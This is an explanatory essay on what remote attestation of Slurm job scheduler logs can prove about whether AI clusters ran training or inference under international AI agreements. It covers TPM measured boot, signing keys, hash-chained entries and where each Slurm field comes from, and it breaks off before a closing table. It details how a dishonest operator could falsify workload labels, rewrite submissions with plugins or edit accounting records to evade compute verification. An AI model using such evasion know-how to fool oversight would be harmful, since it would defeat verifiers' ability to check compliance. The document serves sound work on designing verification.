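# What remote attestation of a job scheduler log proves about AI workloads

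## Job logs, attestation and the question of workload type

A large computing cluster keeps a job log, which records which pieces of work ran on which machines, when, for how long and for whom. Data centers have long used these logs for billing and planning. Researchers who work on rules for AI now also want to use them as evidence, which could help show a regulator or a rival government that a data center is keeping to an agreement. Security hardware makes the logs more useful as evidence because it lets the data center prove to someone far away that an approved program wrote the log and that nobody has edited the entries since.

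One such entry records that job 48213 occupied 512 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, for six days, and lists its workload type as "inference". The agreement in force allows this data center to run existing AI models but not to train new ones. The signature on the entry is valid, and both sides approved the program that wrote it. Someone who has never been inside the building has to decide whether the GPUs were used to answer users' questions or to train a model, and these facts, including the valid signature, are compatible with either.

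The job is hypothetical, but its format is close to one in a real proposal. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Dean and Larsen propose that every AI company keep a database of all the GPU-hours it uses and assign each workload one of four types: R&D, external inference (serving customers), internal inference, or monitoring. The company would add up the hours, publish each type's share and let an outside auditor check the figures. In their illustration of a company that slows down, work to make models more capable falls from 66% of compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. The accuracy of percentages like these depends on whether the type field is filled in correctly.

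### Training and inference

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Inference means using a trained network without changing its weights. The input, such as a question split into word fragments called tokens, goes through the network's layers once, in what is called a forward pass, to predict the next token. To write a long answer, the software runs repeated forward passes, adding each new token to the input for the next pass.

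Training begins with a forward pass as well. The software then compares the prediction with the desired output, expresses the error as a single number, the loss L, and works backward through the layers to find how the loss would change with each weight. This backward pass yields the gradient ∇L. A weight update follows, which in its simplest form is

w_new = w_old − η ∇L(w_old),

where η is a small step size. By the usual rule of thumb, a forward pass costs about two arithmetic operations per weight per token and a backward pass about four, so a token of training costs roughly three times as much as a token of inference. When many GPUs share a training run, they also have to exchange gradients with one another, which takes far more network capacity than sending out finished text.

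The two activities therefore differ inside the machine, but they also overlap. In reinforcement learning, a common late stage of training, the model produces many attempts at a task, a grading program scores them, and then the weights change. Producing these attempts, called rollouts, consists of forward passes. Dean and Larsen count rollouts as internal inference, and their database has a separate column for whether a piece of inference feeds into training. Without such a column, an operator could truthfully label part of a training run "inference". An agreement that depends on the word "inference" has to define it before anyone can verify compliance.

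### Why an agreement would draw the line there

The usual reason for restricting training and permitting inference is that training produces new capabilities, and with them new dangers, while inference delivers the benefits of existing models. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), limits the number of operations that may go into training and leaves current AI applications in use. IFP, a Washington think tank, takes a milder position but suggests a similar split. If automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, it says, one option is to steer compute and talent toward inference and new applications. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, a 2026 paper on electrical monitoring, also treats idling and inference as permitted and training as prohibited.

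In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) chose the absence of large training runs as one of their three example goals, partly because the size of a run is sometimes a proxy for risk and partly because the goal divides cleanly into things a verifier can check. They would prefer a rule tied to evidence that a particular model is safe, but they think the science of AI safety is too undeveloped to support one.

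Some researchers criticize rules that single out training. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, observes that capability increasingly comes after training, through extra computation on each answer and software that lets a model act as an agent. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that if a rule delays only training runs, unused software improvements pile up and may cause a sudden jump in capability once somebody approves the next run. Lifland prefers to cap the share of compute that goes to AI research. That rule also requires a verifier to know what the compute was for, and Lifland argues that the same is true of nearly every plan to slow AI development short of switching off the GPUs.

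The question became pressing in the second half of 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) describes growing interest in checking only that monitored machines run inference from permitted models, which could support a global pause on training. Lui cautions against putting most of the effort into this approach, because verifying training, though harder, would let some training continue.

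In the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, because the technical tools are not ready. Working tools would let the data centers turn back on. An operator under such a treaty would have a strong motive to produce records that label its workloads as inference.

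### Who might be lying

The operator owns and runs the data center and has to show compliance. The verifier, which may be a regulator, a treaty body or a rival state, checks that compliance. Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes this situation from the usual kind of verification in computer science, where developers examine a system they fully control. An outside verifier receives only the signals of compliance that come from the actor running the system.

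Suppose the operator is honest and a user lies. A cloud customer rents 512 GPUs, names the job "chat-serving" and uses it to train a model. The operator wants to know what the job is doing, and its staff can find out because they hold administrator rights on the machines and can inspect the program, the network traffic and the power draw. This still takes work. NVIDIA's *Validating GPU Platforms with Runtime AI Inventory* (2026) notes that when teams deploy AI through tools such as Slurm, a widely used job scheduler, tracking what runs requires visibility beyond the platform's configuration. This is an engineering problem that both the operator and the verifier want solved.

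If the operator lies, it can use the same administrator rights to deceive the verifier. Its staff choose the labels, write the program that runs under them and configure the machines that report on it. Approved logging software will run correctly even when they give it false inputs.

Some cases fall in between. Dean and Larsen name three dangers that would remain even with better reporting by companies: deception by executives, gaming of the reported figures (which can happen without an outright lie, for instance when a company misclassifies work that makes its models more capable), and internal conspiracies that the leadership does not know about. In the last case, the log is false even though the directors are honest. For the verifier, conspirators with administrator rights are equivalent to a lying operator because they control the inputs.

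Ansari's review of twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference shows how much the difference matters. Fifteen rely on technology already in commercial production. But Ansari finds that this readiness holds only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low to medium capability, and rates none of the twenty adequate against a highly capable state. These ratings are expert judgments, not the results of attacks on working systems, and a second rater re-scored only a sample of the readiness ratings, so the pessimistic finding rests mostly on argument. The argument is strong, though, because a state-backed operator can prepare the software, staff and building together.

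International agreements put the verifier in this position. Scher and Thiergart assume well-resourced state actors who try to subvert the checks, and suggest picturing the United States and China verifying each other. An attested log therefore has to withstand a lying operator, and from here on "the operator" means one that may lie and that controls what goes into its log.

### The scheduler and the cryptography

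A cluster usually has more work waiting than it can run at once, so software called the scheduler accepts jobs, assigns machines to them and records what it did. On each machine, a smaller program called the node agent starts the assigned job and reports its resource use back to the scheduler. Whoever submits a job can attach a job label, which is text such as a name or a comment. The logger, a part of the scheduler stack, turns the scheduler's records, the node agent's reports and the job labels into signed log entries. The scheduler handles a job as a request for machines and a command to run on them, so it can start a training program and a chat service by the same steps.

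Three pieces of cryptography protect the result. The first is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the common SHA-256 standard. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. A hash can therefore stand in for a large program or a month of log entries.

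The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature over a file, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key signed exactly that file. If somebody later changes "inference" to "training" in the entry for job 48213, the old signature no longer matches the file. The check doesn't show whether "inference" was true when the logger signed it.

Remote attestation guards against the operator replacing the approved logger with a doctored one. Security hardware in the machine hashes the software as it loads and signs a report of these hashes, called measurements. The verifier compares them with the hashes of the software it has reviewed. A match shows which code the machine loaded, but it does not cover the data that code later receives. If the operator labels a job "inference", the approved logger signs that label even if it is false.

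This section assumes that the security hardware and its keys are sound, which is a substantial assumption in December 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that the US government and eight companies, including Google and Microsoft, are urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. False labels would remain a weakness under any signature scheme.

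### Four tasks for the verifier

Even if a verifier could establish the true type of every logged job, other verification tasks would remain. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks. It considers computing on the scale of thousands of AI chips over several months, and uses "declared" to mean self-reported. The right-hand column below assesses an attested scheduler log against each task.

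| Task | What the verifier has to establish | What the log contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Declared uses are accurate | The operator generated its models and their outputs as it claims | A fixed claim to test, without the test |
| Declared uses comply | The declared models, data and code have the properties that the rules require | A comparison of label and rule, useful if the label is true |
| No undeclared uses of declared clusters | The operator has accounted for all use of its known data centers | A total of recorded GPU-hours to set against capacity |
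| No undeclared clusters | Nobody has hidden data centers or large scattered collections of chips that could serve for violations | Nothing |

An attested log is thus a declaration that is unusually well protected against later revision. Other cryptography can prove more about single outputs. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes how a provider can commit to a particular model and then prove that this model produced each response. Such a proof removes the need to trust the operator's word about a response, but it does not show what the cluster did with the rest of its time.

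Compute accounting deals with that remaining time. In Scher and Thiergart's version, a data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier confirms the registry, and the data center then argues that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has 10,000 × 720 = 7.2 million GPU-hours in a 30-day month. If its log accounts for 6.9 million, the remainder is 300,000, or about 417 GPUs running all month. If 2 million of the logged "inference" hours were actually training, the remainder would still be 300,000. The accounting works only after someone has shown that the entries are accurate, so a false label undermines compute accounting as well as the classification of the workload.

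Opinions differ on how soon a verifier could show whether compute was used for training or inference. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' Scientific Advisory Board, lists this allocation among the things that can be verified today or in the near future. Baker and colleagues expect that an operator could probably circumvent the technical methods until research makes substantial progress. Their assessment is the better guide here because they test each method against states determined to conceal a violation. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* doubts that checking only the overall split between training and inference would be enough, even if a verifier could do it.

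Baker and colleagues examine a method in which AI chips would log traces of their own activity for confidential analysis. They think this would give the clearest view of how a chip is used, but they also see unsolved technical problems and severe security risks, such as suppliers whom the verifier cannot trust. A scheduler log gives less direct evidence because the scheduler does not carry out the computation. It receives information about the GPUs as text and numbers from users and from programs on machines that the operator runs.

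## From approved code to a signed log entry

A remote verifier can rely on the signature on the entry for job 48213 only if the verifier can trace it to a program that both sides have reviewed. Remote attestation links the reviewed program to the running logger, and a signing key that only the approved logger can use links that logger to the signature.

### Who attests to what

The usual vocabulary comes from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as RFC 9334. An attester is the machine whose trustworthiness is in question. It produces evidence, which consists of claims. A claim is any asserted piece of information, often a name with a value, such as the hash of a particular file. The verifier compares the claims with reference values, which are the values an acceptable machine would produce.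 It passes the result to a relying party, which decides how to act on it. Under an AI agreement, one treaty body could be both verifier and relying party.

RFC 9334 divides the attester into a target environment and an attesting environment, which examines the target and signs the findings. The RFC requires claims to be collected in a way that prevents the target from misreporting its own trustworthiness, and it assumes enough isolation between the two environments that the target cannot forge evidence about itself. It also acknowledges that a verifier judging an application may have to assume that the firmware or software beneath it reports accurately. The assurance is stronger when the information comes from hardware or from code in read-only memory.

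Hardware can meet this requirement for the logger's code, because the hash of a file depends only on the file. The requirement is harder to meet for job records. RFC 9334 allows evidence to include telemetry, so an operator could present its job records as claims about the cluster. The cluster would then be the target environment, and the logger would collect the claims. But the operator controls what the cluster reports, so the claims can be false.

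### Measured boot

A server starts in stages: code in read-only memory, then firmware, a bootloader, the operating system kernel and finally applications such as the logger. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next before handing control to it. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component whose current specification is the Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library* (2026), keeps the hashes in registers. A typical TPM has only 24 of them, according to the UAPI Group's *Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which lists what Linux systems record in each register.

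The TPM never overwrites such a register with a new hash. It combines the new hash with the old contents, an operation known as extending:

r_new = H(r_old ∥ m)

Here r_old is the current content of the register, m is the hash of the stage about to run, ∥ means joining the two end to end, and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The register starts at zero, so after three stages it holds

r₃ = H(H(H(0 ∥ m₁) ∥ m₂) ∥ m₃).

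Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that nobody can remove a measurement once it is recorded, because the hash is one-way. If the operator installs a doctored bootloader, the firmware records its hash before the bootloader runs. The bootloader can then add hashes but cannot remove its own. Loading the same stages in a different order also produces a different register value. The operator can clear the boot registers only by restarting the machine, which also restarts the measuring.

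A person can't tell from a value like r₃ which components were measured, so the machine also keeps a measurement log that lists each component with its hash. The Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log* explains that this log is more informative than the registers but not trustworthy on its own. The verifier repeats each extend operation in the log, in order, and checks that the final value equals the register. If the operator deletes the log entry for a doctored kernel, the two values differ.

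The registers now establish which software loaded and in what order, provided that the first stage measured correctly. This condition matters because a TPM doesn't collect measurements itself and needs another component to supply them, as Birkholz and colleagues point out. Nothing measures the component at the bottom of the chain, called the root of trust. The verifier relies on the manufacturer's assurance that this component works correctly because, according to the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* (2025), nobody could detect its misbehavior.

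On an ordinary server, the operator's administrators could still change the logger's memory after it had loaded. To prevent this, the logger would need to run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose memory the host's operating system and administrators cannot read or alter. Measurement works on the same principle there. *EXIA*, a 2026 conference paper by Huang, Kao and colleagues on attacks against running TEEs, describes AMD's version, in which a security processor hashes the first pages of memory as it installs them.

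### The nonce and the quote

So far, all of this has happened inside the operator's building. To learn the register values, the verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number used only once. The security hardware replies with a signed statement called a quote. According to *TPM2 Quote*, a technical note on the format, a quote includes data supplied by the caller (here, the nonce), a clock, a count of resets, the firmware version, the selection of registers and a single hash of their values.

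The nonce lets the verifier know that genuine hardware signed these register values after the request went out. Without it, an operator could save a good quote in January, load a doctored logger in February and send the January quote whenever the verifier asked.

A signed response to a nonce does not establish how old the signed values are. If a server starts on November 1 and answers a nonce on December 5, its December signature covers hashes from November. Birkholz and colleagues state that a verifier cannot use a nonce to distinguish new claims from old ones that the machine has only just signed. They add that the machine's state may change immediately after it produces the evidence.

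A related problem is that the start and end times in a job record may come from a clock that the operator sets. Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs have no clock of their own and cannot trust the one outside. A verifier can partly get around this with nonces. If the logger copies into an entry a nonce that the verifier issued on Monday, and the verifier receives the signed entry on Tuesday, the logger must have written the entry between those two moments. The nonce does not show when the job ran.

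### Reference values

The verifier now compares the signed values with its reference values for the approved build, which is one exact compiled version of the logger and the software beneath it. If the values match, this machine loaded the approved software.

How much the match proves depends on how the verifier obtained the reference values. Ideally, the verifier reviews the source code, compiles it and hashes the result. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that this requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. It adds that full reproducibility is not yet the norm. Without it, the verifier has to trust whoever compiled the code. The Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) likewise says that a software hash is meaningful only once it is connected to something real,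 such as an audit. The article recommends publishing the software together with a transparency log, a public record that nobody can alter afterwards. An operator could then no longer introduce a malicious build unnoticed, although the log does not guarantee that anyone has inspected the code.

Someone also has to decide which values count as approved, and an attacker who can change those values defeats the procedure. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the research organization MITRE, describes a design in which the platform's vendor sets the values for the kernel and monitoring tools, and customers cannot override them. The party that runs an application sets the values for that application. This suits a company protecting itself against intruders. Under an AI agreement, however, that party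 is the operator being checked, so the verifier would have to set the application's values.

Spina and colleagues describe another arrangement that would need changing, in which a cloud provider's own service checks part of the hardware evidence and issues a signed token to confirm that it is valid. If the cloud provider is also the operator, the verifier is again relying on the operator's word.

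Even a perfect match covers only the machine that sent the quote. The node agents that report on jobs run on other machines, possibly thousands, and each needs its own attestation. The verifier also cannot yet tell whether the approved build wrote a given line in the job log.

### The signing key

A key ties the build to the log entries. The TPM can seal a secret so that it is available only when chosen registers hold an approved state. The UAPI Group describes one form of this rule that requires exact register values and another that accepts any values signed with a particular key pair. The signed form makes updates easier because the holder of the approving key can admit a new build by signing its expected values. That holder can also admit a doctored build, so the operator should not have sole control of the approving key.

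If the log-signing key is sealed so that it opens only for the approved build, a valid signature on an entry is evidence that the approved build was running. The Trusted Computing Group's framework calls this implicit attestation. The verifier then doesn't need to request a quote for every entry. But a signature from a sealed key looks exactly like one from a key in an ordinary file, so the framework requires an endorsement, for example from the manufacturer, that the restriction exists.

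Alternatively, the logger can generate its own key pair inside the TEE when it starts and include the public key in the attestation. The private key never leaves the TEE and disappears when the machine restarts, so each restart requires a new key and a new check.

Under either design, the machine must be checked before it uses the key. Gloria Z warns about a window in which a machine holds sensitive data before anyone outside has verified it. For a log, the equivalent would be validly signed entries from a logger that nobody had checked. If the check comes first, a signature shows that the machine was in the approved state when it obtained the key.

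### A chain of three entries

Separate signatures on separate entries would not stop the operator from removing one or changing their order. The logger therefore links them with the same operation that the TPM uses for its registers. If eᵢ is the text of entry number i, the logger computes

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ∥ eᵢ)

and signs hᵢ. Each value depends on the current entry and, through the previous value, on everything before it.

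In a toy version that can be worked by hand, each entry is just a number of GPUs, and a simple rule replaces SHA-256. The rule adds the entry to the previous value, squares the sum and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. The log holds jobs of 64, 512 and 128 GPUs, in that order, and the second is job 48213. The operator later changes 512 to 64 to make that job look small.

| Entry | GPUs as logged | Value as logged | GPUs after the change | Value after the change |
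|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | (0 + 64)² → 108 | 64 | (0 + 64)² → 108 |
| 2 | 512 | (108 + 512)² → 555 | 64 | (108 + 64)² → 671 |
| 3 | 128 | (555 + 128)² → 890 | 128 | (671 + 128)² → 321 |

The logger signed 555 for the second entry, but the altered text gives 671, so the signature check fails. The third entry also fails, although its text is unchanged, because its value is calculated from the second entry's value. A verifier that kept only the last value, 890, would still detect the change, because recalculating it gives 321.

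The toy rule has a flaw that shows why the choice of hash function matters. If the operator writes 269 GPUs in the second entry instead of 64, (108 + 269)² again leaves 555, so every later value and signature remains valid. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a substitute.

Some tampering leaves the arithmetic intact. If the operator deletes the third entry, the remaining two form a valid chain, and only a verifier that has already received 890, or that expects entries on a fixed schedule, will notice. An operator may also be able to save a copy of the logger's state after the first entry and restore it later. The restored logger would accept and sign a different second entry, leaving the operator with two valid histories to choose from. The verifier can catch this by collecting the signed values as the logger produces them, because the second history will contradict a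 value it already holds. Hardware counters that only go up make restoring an old copy harder. If the logger never wrote an entry for a job, the chain has no gap.

### Changes after the software loads

A measurement describes a program at the moment it loads. Huang and colleagues study attacks that happen later, when an attacker sends the running program an input that exploits a bug and overwrites part of its memory. The attacker can then redirect the program or change the data it works on. In a scheduler, if the logger had a bug in how it handles long job names, an operator could take over the logger by submitting a job with a name that exploits the bug. No new file would have loaded, so the boot registers would be unchanged and the next quote would show no sign of the attack.

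Huang and colleagues propose to measure the inputs as well. A component with higher privileges than the application hashes each input before passing it on and extends a running value, much as in a measured boot. A user who knows what the application should have received calculates the expected value and compares it with the measured one. In tests, the method slowed the training of a language model with 124 million parameters by just 0.47%, but the present version works only where the verifier already knows the inputs, for example when a program trains on a public dataset. A scheduler receives a constant stream of job submissions and machine reports that the verifier has never seen. The operator could hand over a complete record of them, and the verifier could then check that the logger had received those exact bytes, but this check would not show whether the labels in them were true.

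Another approach is to keep checking the system while it runs. The framework proposed by Spina and colleagues does this at regular intervals, with a recommended default of 60 seconds. It looks for changes to important kernel structures, programs outside an approved list and unexpected network connections. This shortens the time in which a crude attack can go unnoticed. But the framework is a draft design, and Spina and colleagues acknowledge that such checks miss some attacks. Someone with enough privileges inside the TEE can attach hooks that redirect kernel functions without altering the main structures being checked, and an attacker who stays within the program's normal pattern of behavior triggers no alert. For example, a hijacked logger that writes "inference" where it received "training" would start no new program and open no new connection.

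### Settings and plugins outside the measurement

Two machines can run the same approved scheduler and behave differently because their settings differ. The measurement therefore has to include any feature flags, environment variables and launch arguments that affect what the program does. Gloria Z calls this issue measurement completeness and suspects that gaps in coverage may be the most likely way for attestation to fail, since an adversary can exploit them without breaking any cryptography. Gloria Z cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI design by the security firm Trail of Bits, which heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of vulnerabilities.

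Linux already covers some of this. The UAPI Group's registry assigns one register to the kernel's command line, system credentials and system configuration images, and another to the components of the kernel image. A scheduler's own settings file enters the record only if someone packs it into a measured image or has measured code hash it. The same applies to plugins, including submission plugins that can rewrite a job's fields before the scheduler records them. The framework by Spina and colleagues would detect executable files missing from its list of approved software, but a settings file is not executable, so the list has to include it.

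Some things are left out because nobody can calculate an expected value for data that does not exist yet. The registry therefore advises that registers used to release keys should cover only objects known in advance. Anything that staff adjust from day to day is awkward to include for the same reason, and the jobs themselves cannot be included at all. Gloria Z describes one remedy in the design of the private-AI company Tinfoil. The measured command line fixes the configuration file, and a measured startup program enforces it, so every change of settings needs fresh approval.

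In an August 2026 audit, *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference*, Bednar examined Venice, a commercial service with an encrypted tier for private inference. The user's machine encrypts each prompt with a key taken from an attestation. A gateway inside a TEE decrypts the prompt and passes it to a second attested machine, which forwards it to a GPU server. Bednar confirmed the attestations as far as that second machine. But the measured claims did not cover the model's weights or the software that served the model, so a customer could check every signature and still not have proof of which model had answered.

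The gateway built its code at startup using a stored cache, so the attestation did not identify the exact program that ran. The attestation also could not show whether anyone had added a key for remote login with full administrator rights. On Venice's route, the gateway recorded the result of checking the next machine but continued even if the check failed.

Bednar published the audit on a personal blog and has an interest in the subject as the developer of a tool for using Venice. The audit is one person's work, but Bednar reports that a separate project by Andrew Miller also found that Venice's attestation covered only pieces of the pipeline. Bednar still rates the attestation well above an ordinary provider's promise not to keep records. For an AI agreement, it is worrying that such gaps can arise without malice. A development image and a build cache are ordinary conveniences, so an operator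 that wanted these gaps could introduce them and give the same explanation.

### Entries written after a compromise

Suppose an attacker takes over the logger between the second and third entries of the toy log. If the verifier has already received the signed value 555, the attacker can't change the first two entries without contradicting that value. But the attacker can put anything in the third entry, because the hijacked logger still has access to the signing key and will produce a valid signature over a correct hash. If the verifier had not yet received any values, the attacker could rewrite and re-sign all three entries.

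The verifier may not learn of the compromise until much later. Gloria Z argues that once a vulnerability is known and a fix exists, machines on the older version should immediately count as insecure. For a log kept as evidence, earlier entries also come into doubt. If a bug disclosed in December was present in the logger from June, the verifier cannot rule out that somebody used it in July. The signed values the verifier collected over the summer show that nobody has changed the entries since, but a hijacked logger may have written them.

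An operator that controls the job labels has little need to take over the logger, because it can enter a false label such as "inference" in a form. Taking over the logger requires a bug and some skill, and the operator risks discovery. Attestation is still useful because it forces a dishonest operator to target the logger's inputs instead, so the verifier knows where to look.

### The exact conclusion

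Suppose that, for job 48213, the measurements cover the settings and plugins, the verifier has approved them, no one has compromised the logger, and the signed values arrived on time. The verifier can then be confident that the approved logger received a record listing 512 GPUs, six days and the type "inference", that it processed this record by the agreed rules, and that the resulting entry has not changed since. However, no step from the first hash at startup to the last signature checked whether the record was true.

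## Where each field of a job record comes from

The Slurm scheduler consists of a central controller, a node agent on each machine and a database program that stores the records. A logger for an AI agreement would take its entries from these programs, so the accuracy of a signed entry depends on who or what supplied each field.

Slurm's developer, SchedMD, lists more than 100 fields in *sacct*, its manual for the command that prints job records. They include names, times, machines, memory and energy, but none is for the type of work. An operator that wants Slurm to record "training" or "inference" has to put the word in a free-text field.

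### Text from the user

A user submits a job with a command that specifies which program to run and what machines it needs. The user can also give the job a name, a comment and an account to charge. Slurm keeps the full submission command. A site can make Slurm reject accounts that administrators have not assigned to the user, but the user can enter anything as the name and comment. The database keeps the comment only if the site has enabled that option.

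Supercomputing centers have trouble with these fields even when nobody is trying to deceive them. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025), in *SIREN*, describe the problem on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that uses Slurm. Staff generally know little about a job beyond its name and the name of its program file, and users can easily change both. Most AI software is written in Python, and for Python programs the file name is just that of the Python interpreter. Jakobsche and colleagues built a tool that examines the program itself. It computes a hash that changes only slightly when the file changes slightly, so staff can recognize a new version of a program they already know.

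An older method identified a job's application by its file path. *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (2018) describes software for US research clusters that compared the path of each job's main program with a list of 188 known applications. Of the jobs it could not categorize, 80–90% ran users' own code. A large AI developer's training program would probably go uncategorized too, because such developers write much of their own software.

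Both methods help a verifier less, because a dishonest operator would also control the tool that identifies the programs.

### The Workload Characterization Key

The Workload Characterization Key, or WCKey, is the field whose name comes closest to "workload type". SchedMD's *Workload Characterization Key (WCKey) Management* describes it as a label for accounting. Slurm charges each job to exactly one account, such as a university department's, and the key lets a site add up usage in a second way. If the physics and computer science departments both work on a climate model, their jobs can share the key "climate_model", and a report on that key gives the project's total usage.

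Once a site turns on key tracking, users choose a key by adding an option to the submission command. By default, Slurm accepts any string and creates the key when the first job that uses it starts. SchedMD points out that a typo therefore creates a new key without warning. If a user doesn't specify a key, Slurm records their default key with an asterisk in front, so a manager can see that the user didn't choose it.

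Nielsen (2026) asked in *Guidance for the use of TrackWCKey*, a support request from the Technical University of Denmark, whether a group of users could invent keys for their own projects. A SchedMD engineer confirmed that they could use any string without an administrator defining it first. Nielsen concluded that a key is "simply a tag" that users may or may not attach to their jobs.

A site can also enforce keys. Slurm then rejects a job at submission unless an administrator has already assigned the named key to that user. Slurm only looks up the user and key in a table, so if an administrator has assigned the key "inference" to Dana, Slurm will accept a training run that Dana submits under that key.

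Enforcement could still be useful under an AI agreement. The verifier could require a fixed set of keys, such as the four workload types that Dean and Larsen propose, and Slurm would reject jobs with any other key. The operator could assign the key for external inference only to the team that runs its chat product. A researcher who wanted to hide a training run under that key would need help from that team or an administrator. This protects an honest operator against dishonest users, but it does little if the operator is dishonest, because its administrators can assign any key to any user with a single command.

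Slurm can also print the total hours under each key, which is close to the kind of report that Dean and Larsen want companies to publish. The addition would be correct even if users had attached the wrong keys to half the jobs.

### Scripts that rewrite a submission

The text in the record may differ from what the user typed. Slurm lets each site write a submission plugin, code that the controller runs on every new job. According to SchedMD's *Job Submit Plugin API*, the plugin receives the user's parameters and can log them, change them or reject the job. Sites use plugins for routine tasks, such as refusing jobs that have no time limit.

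The same code can change a label. Suppose a researcher submits a job called "pretrain-v7". A script of a few lines can replace the name and the key with "inference-serving" and delete the comment before the controller records them. The signed entry then shows a false label next to the username of an honest researcher, who may never find out. If the script leaves the stored submission command unchanged and that command contains "pretrain-v7", a logger can flag the job by comparing the command with the job name.

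The verifier can counter this by including plugins in the measurement, but this is harder for Lua scripts, a common type of plugin. Slurm tries to load the script file again for every submission, so if an administrator edits it, the next job will go through the new version while the hash taken at startup still matches the old one. The approved software would have to hash the script each time it loads, or keep it on storage that nobody can alter. With either precaution, the verifier can read the script and rule out hidden rewriting, though the operator can still tell the researcher to type "inference-serving".

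Slurm can also run filters on the user's side, before a submission reaches the controller. One of them logs all the options of each submission. SchedMD's *slurm.conf*, the manual for the main configuration file, warns that unless this filter is last in the list, the values it logs may differ from those the controller receives. A site that lists its filters in the wrong order could therefore have an inaccurate record of its users' submissions.

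### Decisions of the scheduler

Slurm supplies the job number, the submission, start and end times, the list of machines and the resources it allocated. These fields are more reliable than the labels because they describe Slurm's own actions. If approved scheduler software records that it assigned 512 machines to a job, then it did assign them.

Settings still determine what goes into these fields. By default, Slurm tracks processors, memory, machines and energy, but not GPUs, according to SchedMD. Unless the site adds GPUs to the list, the accounts show how many machines a job used but not how many GPUs, even if it used thousands. If a site tracks GPUs by model without keeping an overall count, and a user requests GPUs without naming a model, the recorded model may not match the one the job received. That matters to a verifier estimating computing power, since a new GPU can be several times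 as fast as an old one. The operator also writes the configuration file that describes the machines Slurm manages.

Restarts can also make a job look shorter than it was. When Slurm restarts a job, it keeps the same job number but creates a separate record for the new run. The command for printing records shows only the latest run by default. A job that ran for 29 days, restarted and then ran for one more day would appear in the default listing as a one-day job. The logger should therefore sign a record for every run.

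### Reports from the machines

The node agents supply the figures on resource use. According to Debian's *accounting.shtml*, a copy of Slurm's accounting guide, Slurm collects readings such as processor time and memory for each task at set intervals, and again when a part of the job starts or ends. Slurm collects energy readings only if the site turns the feature on, and it takes them for a whole machine, so the figure for a job is accurate only if the job had the machine to itself.

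The machine also sends Slurm the exit code, a number that indicates whether a job succeeded. This is normally the number the job's script returns, so a script can report success after a failure.

False readings can enter the record without any dishonesty. In *Bogus ConsumedEnergyRaw values from sacct*, Nielsen (2024) reported a 42-hour job on one machine that had supposedly used 218.8 billion joules. That is an average of 1,447 kilowatts, on a type of machine that typically draws 600 to 700 watts. Two other jobs, each minutes long, had values above 18 quintillion joules. A SchedMD engineer explained that these values stood for a missing reading, possibly because the node agent had restarted.

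Nielsen asked SchedMD to add sanity checks. An approved logger could include one that multiplies each machine's maximum power by the job's duration and flags any energy figure above the result. This check would have caught all three jobs, but it would not catch a false figure within the possible range, which an operator could produce by forging the hardware readings.

### Changes after the job has ended

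Some fields can change after a job ends. SchedMD's November 2026 manual for *sacctmgr*, the command that manages the database, lists seven: the WCKey, three comment fields, a free-text field called "extra", a metadata document of up to one mebibyte and the derived exit code. Users can edit some of these on their own jobs, including the derived exit code if they disagree with Slurm's record of whether the job succeeded. Administrators can change the WCKey on many jobs at once, so they could relabel a year of "pretraining" jobs as "inference-serving".

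According to the manual, only those seven fields can change. But the manual also explains how to overwrite a finished job's resource figures, and warns that doing so permanently erases the original value.

Administrators can also alter times through a repair function for jobs that finished without the database recording their end. According to Arch Linux's copy of the *sacctmgr* manual, the repair sets the end time to the latest of the job's submission, eligibility and start times. For a job that ran, this is normally the start time, so a 30-day job would have a length of zero after the repair, and its GPU-hours would disappear from the totals.

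Administrators can also delete old job records, and the deletion is permanent unless they archive the records first. Slurm keeps a history of changes to accounts and similar settings, including who made them, but administrators can delete this history too.

Whether administrators can falsify a signed log by editing the database depends on where the logger gets its data. If it signs a monthly export from the database, administrators have up to a month to edit the records beforehand. If it signs each record as the controller produces it, a later edit to the database doesn't change the signed entry, and the verifier can find the mismatch. The second design is clearly better and takes little extra work. It prevents false entries caused by database edits, but not entries that were already false when the job ended.

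### A 30-day job, field by field

Suppose a log lists a job labeled "inference-serving" that occupied 4,096 GPUs for 30 days in October. The site tracks GPUs and energy, the verifier has approved the scheduler software, and the logger signs records as the controller produces them. The table covers each field of this hypothetical record.

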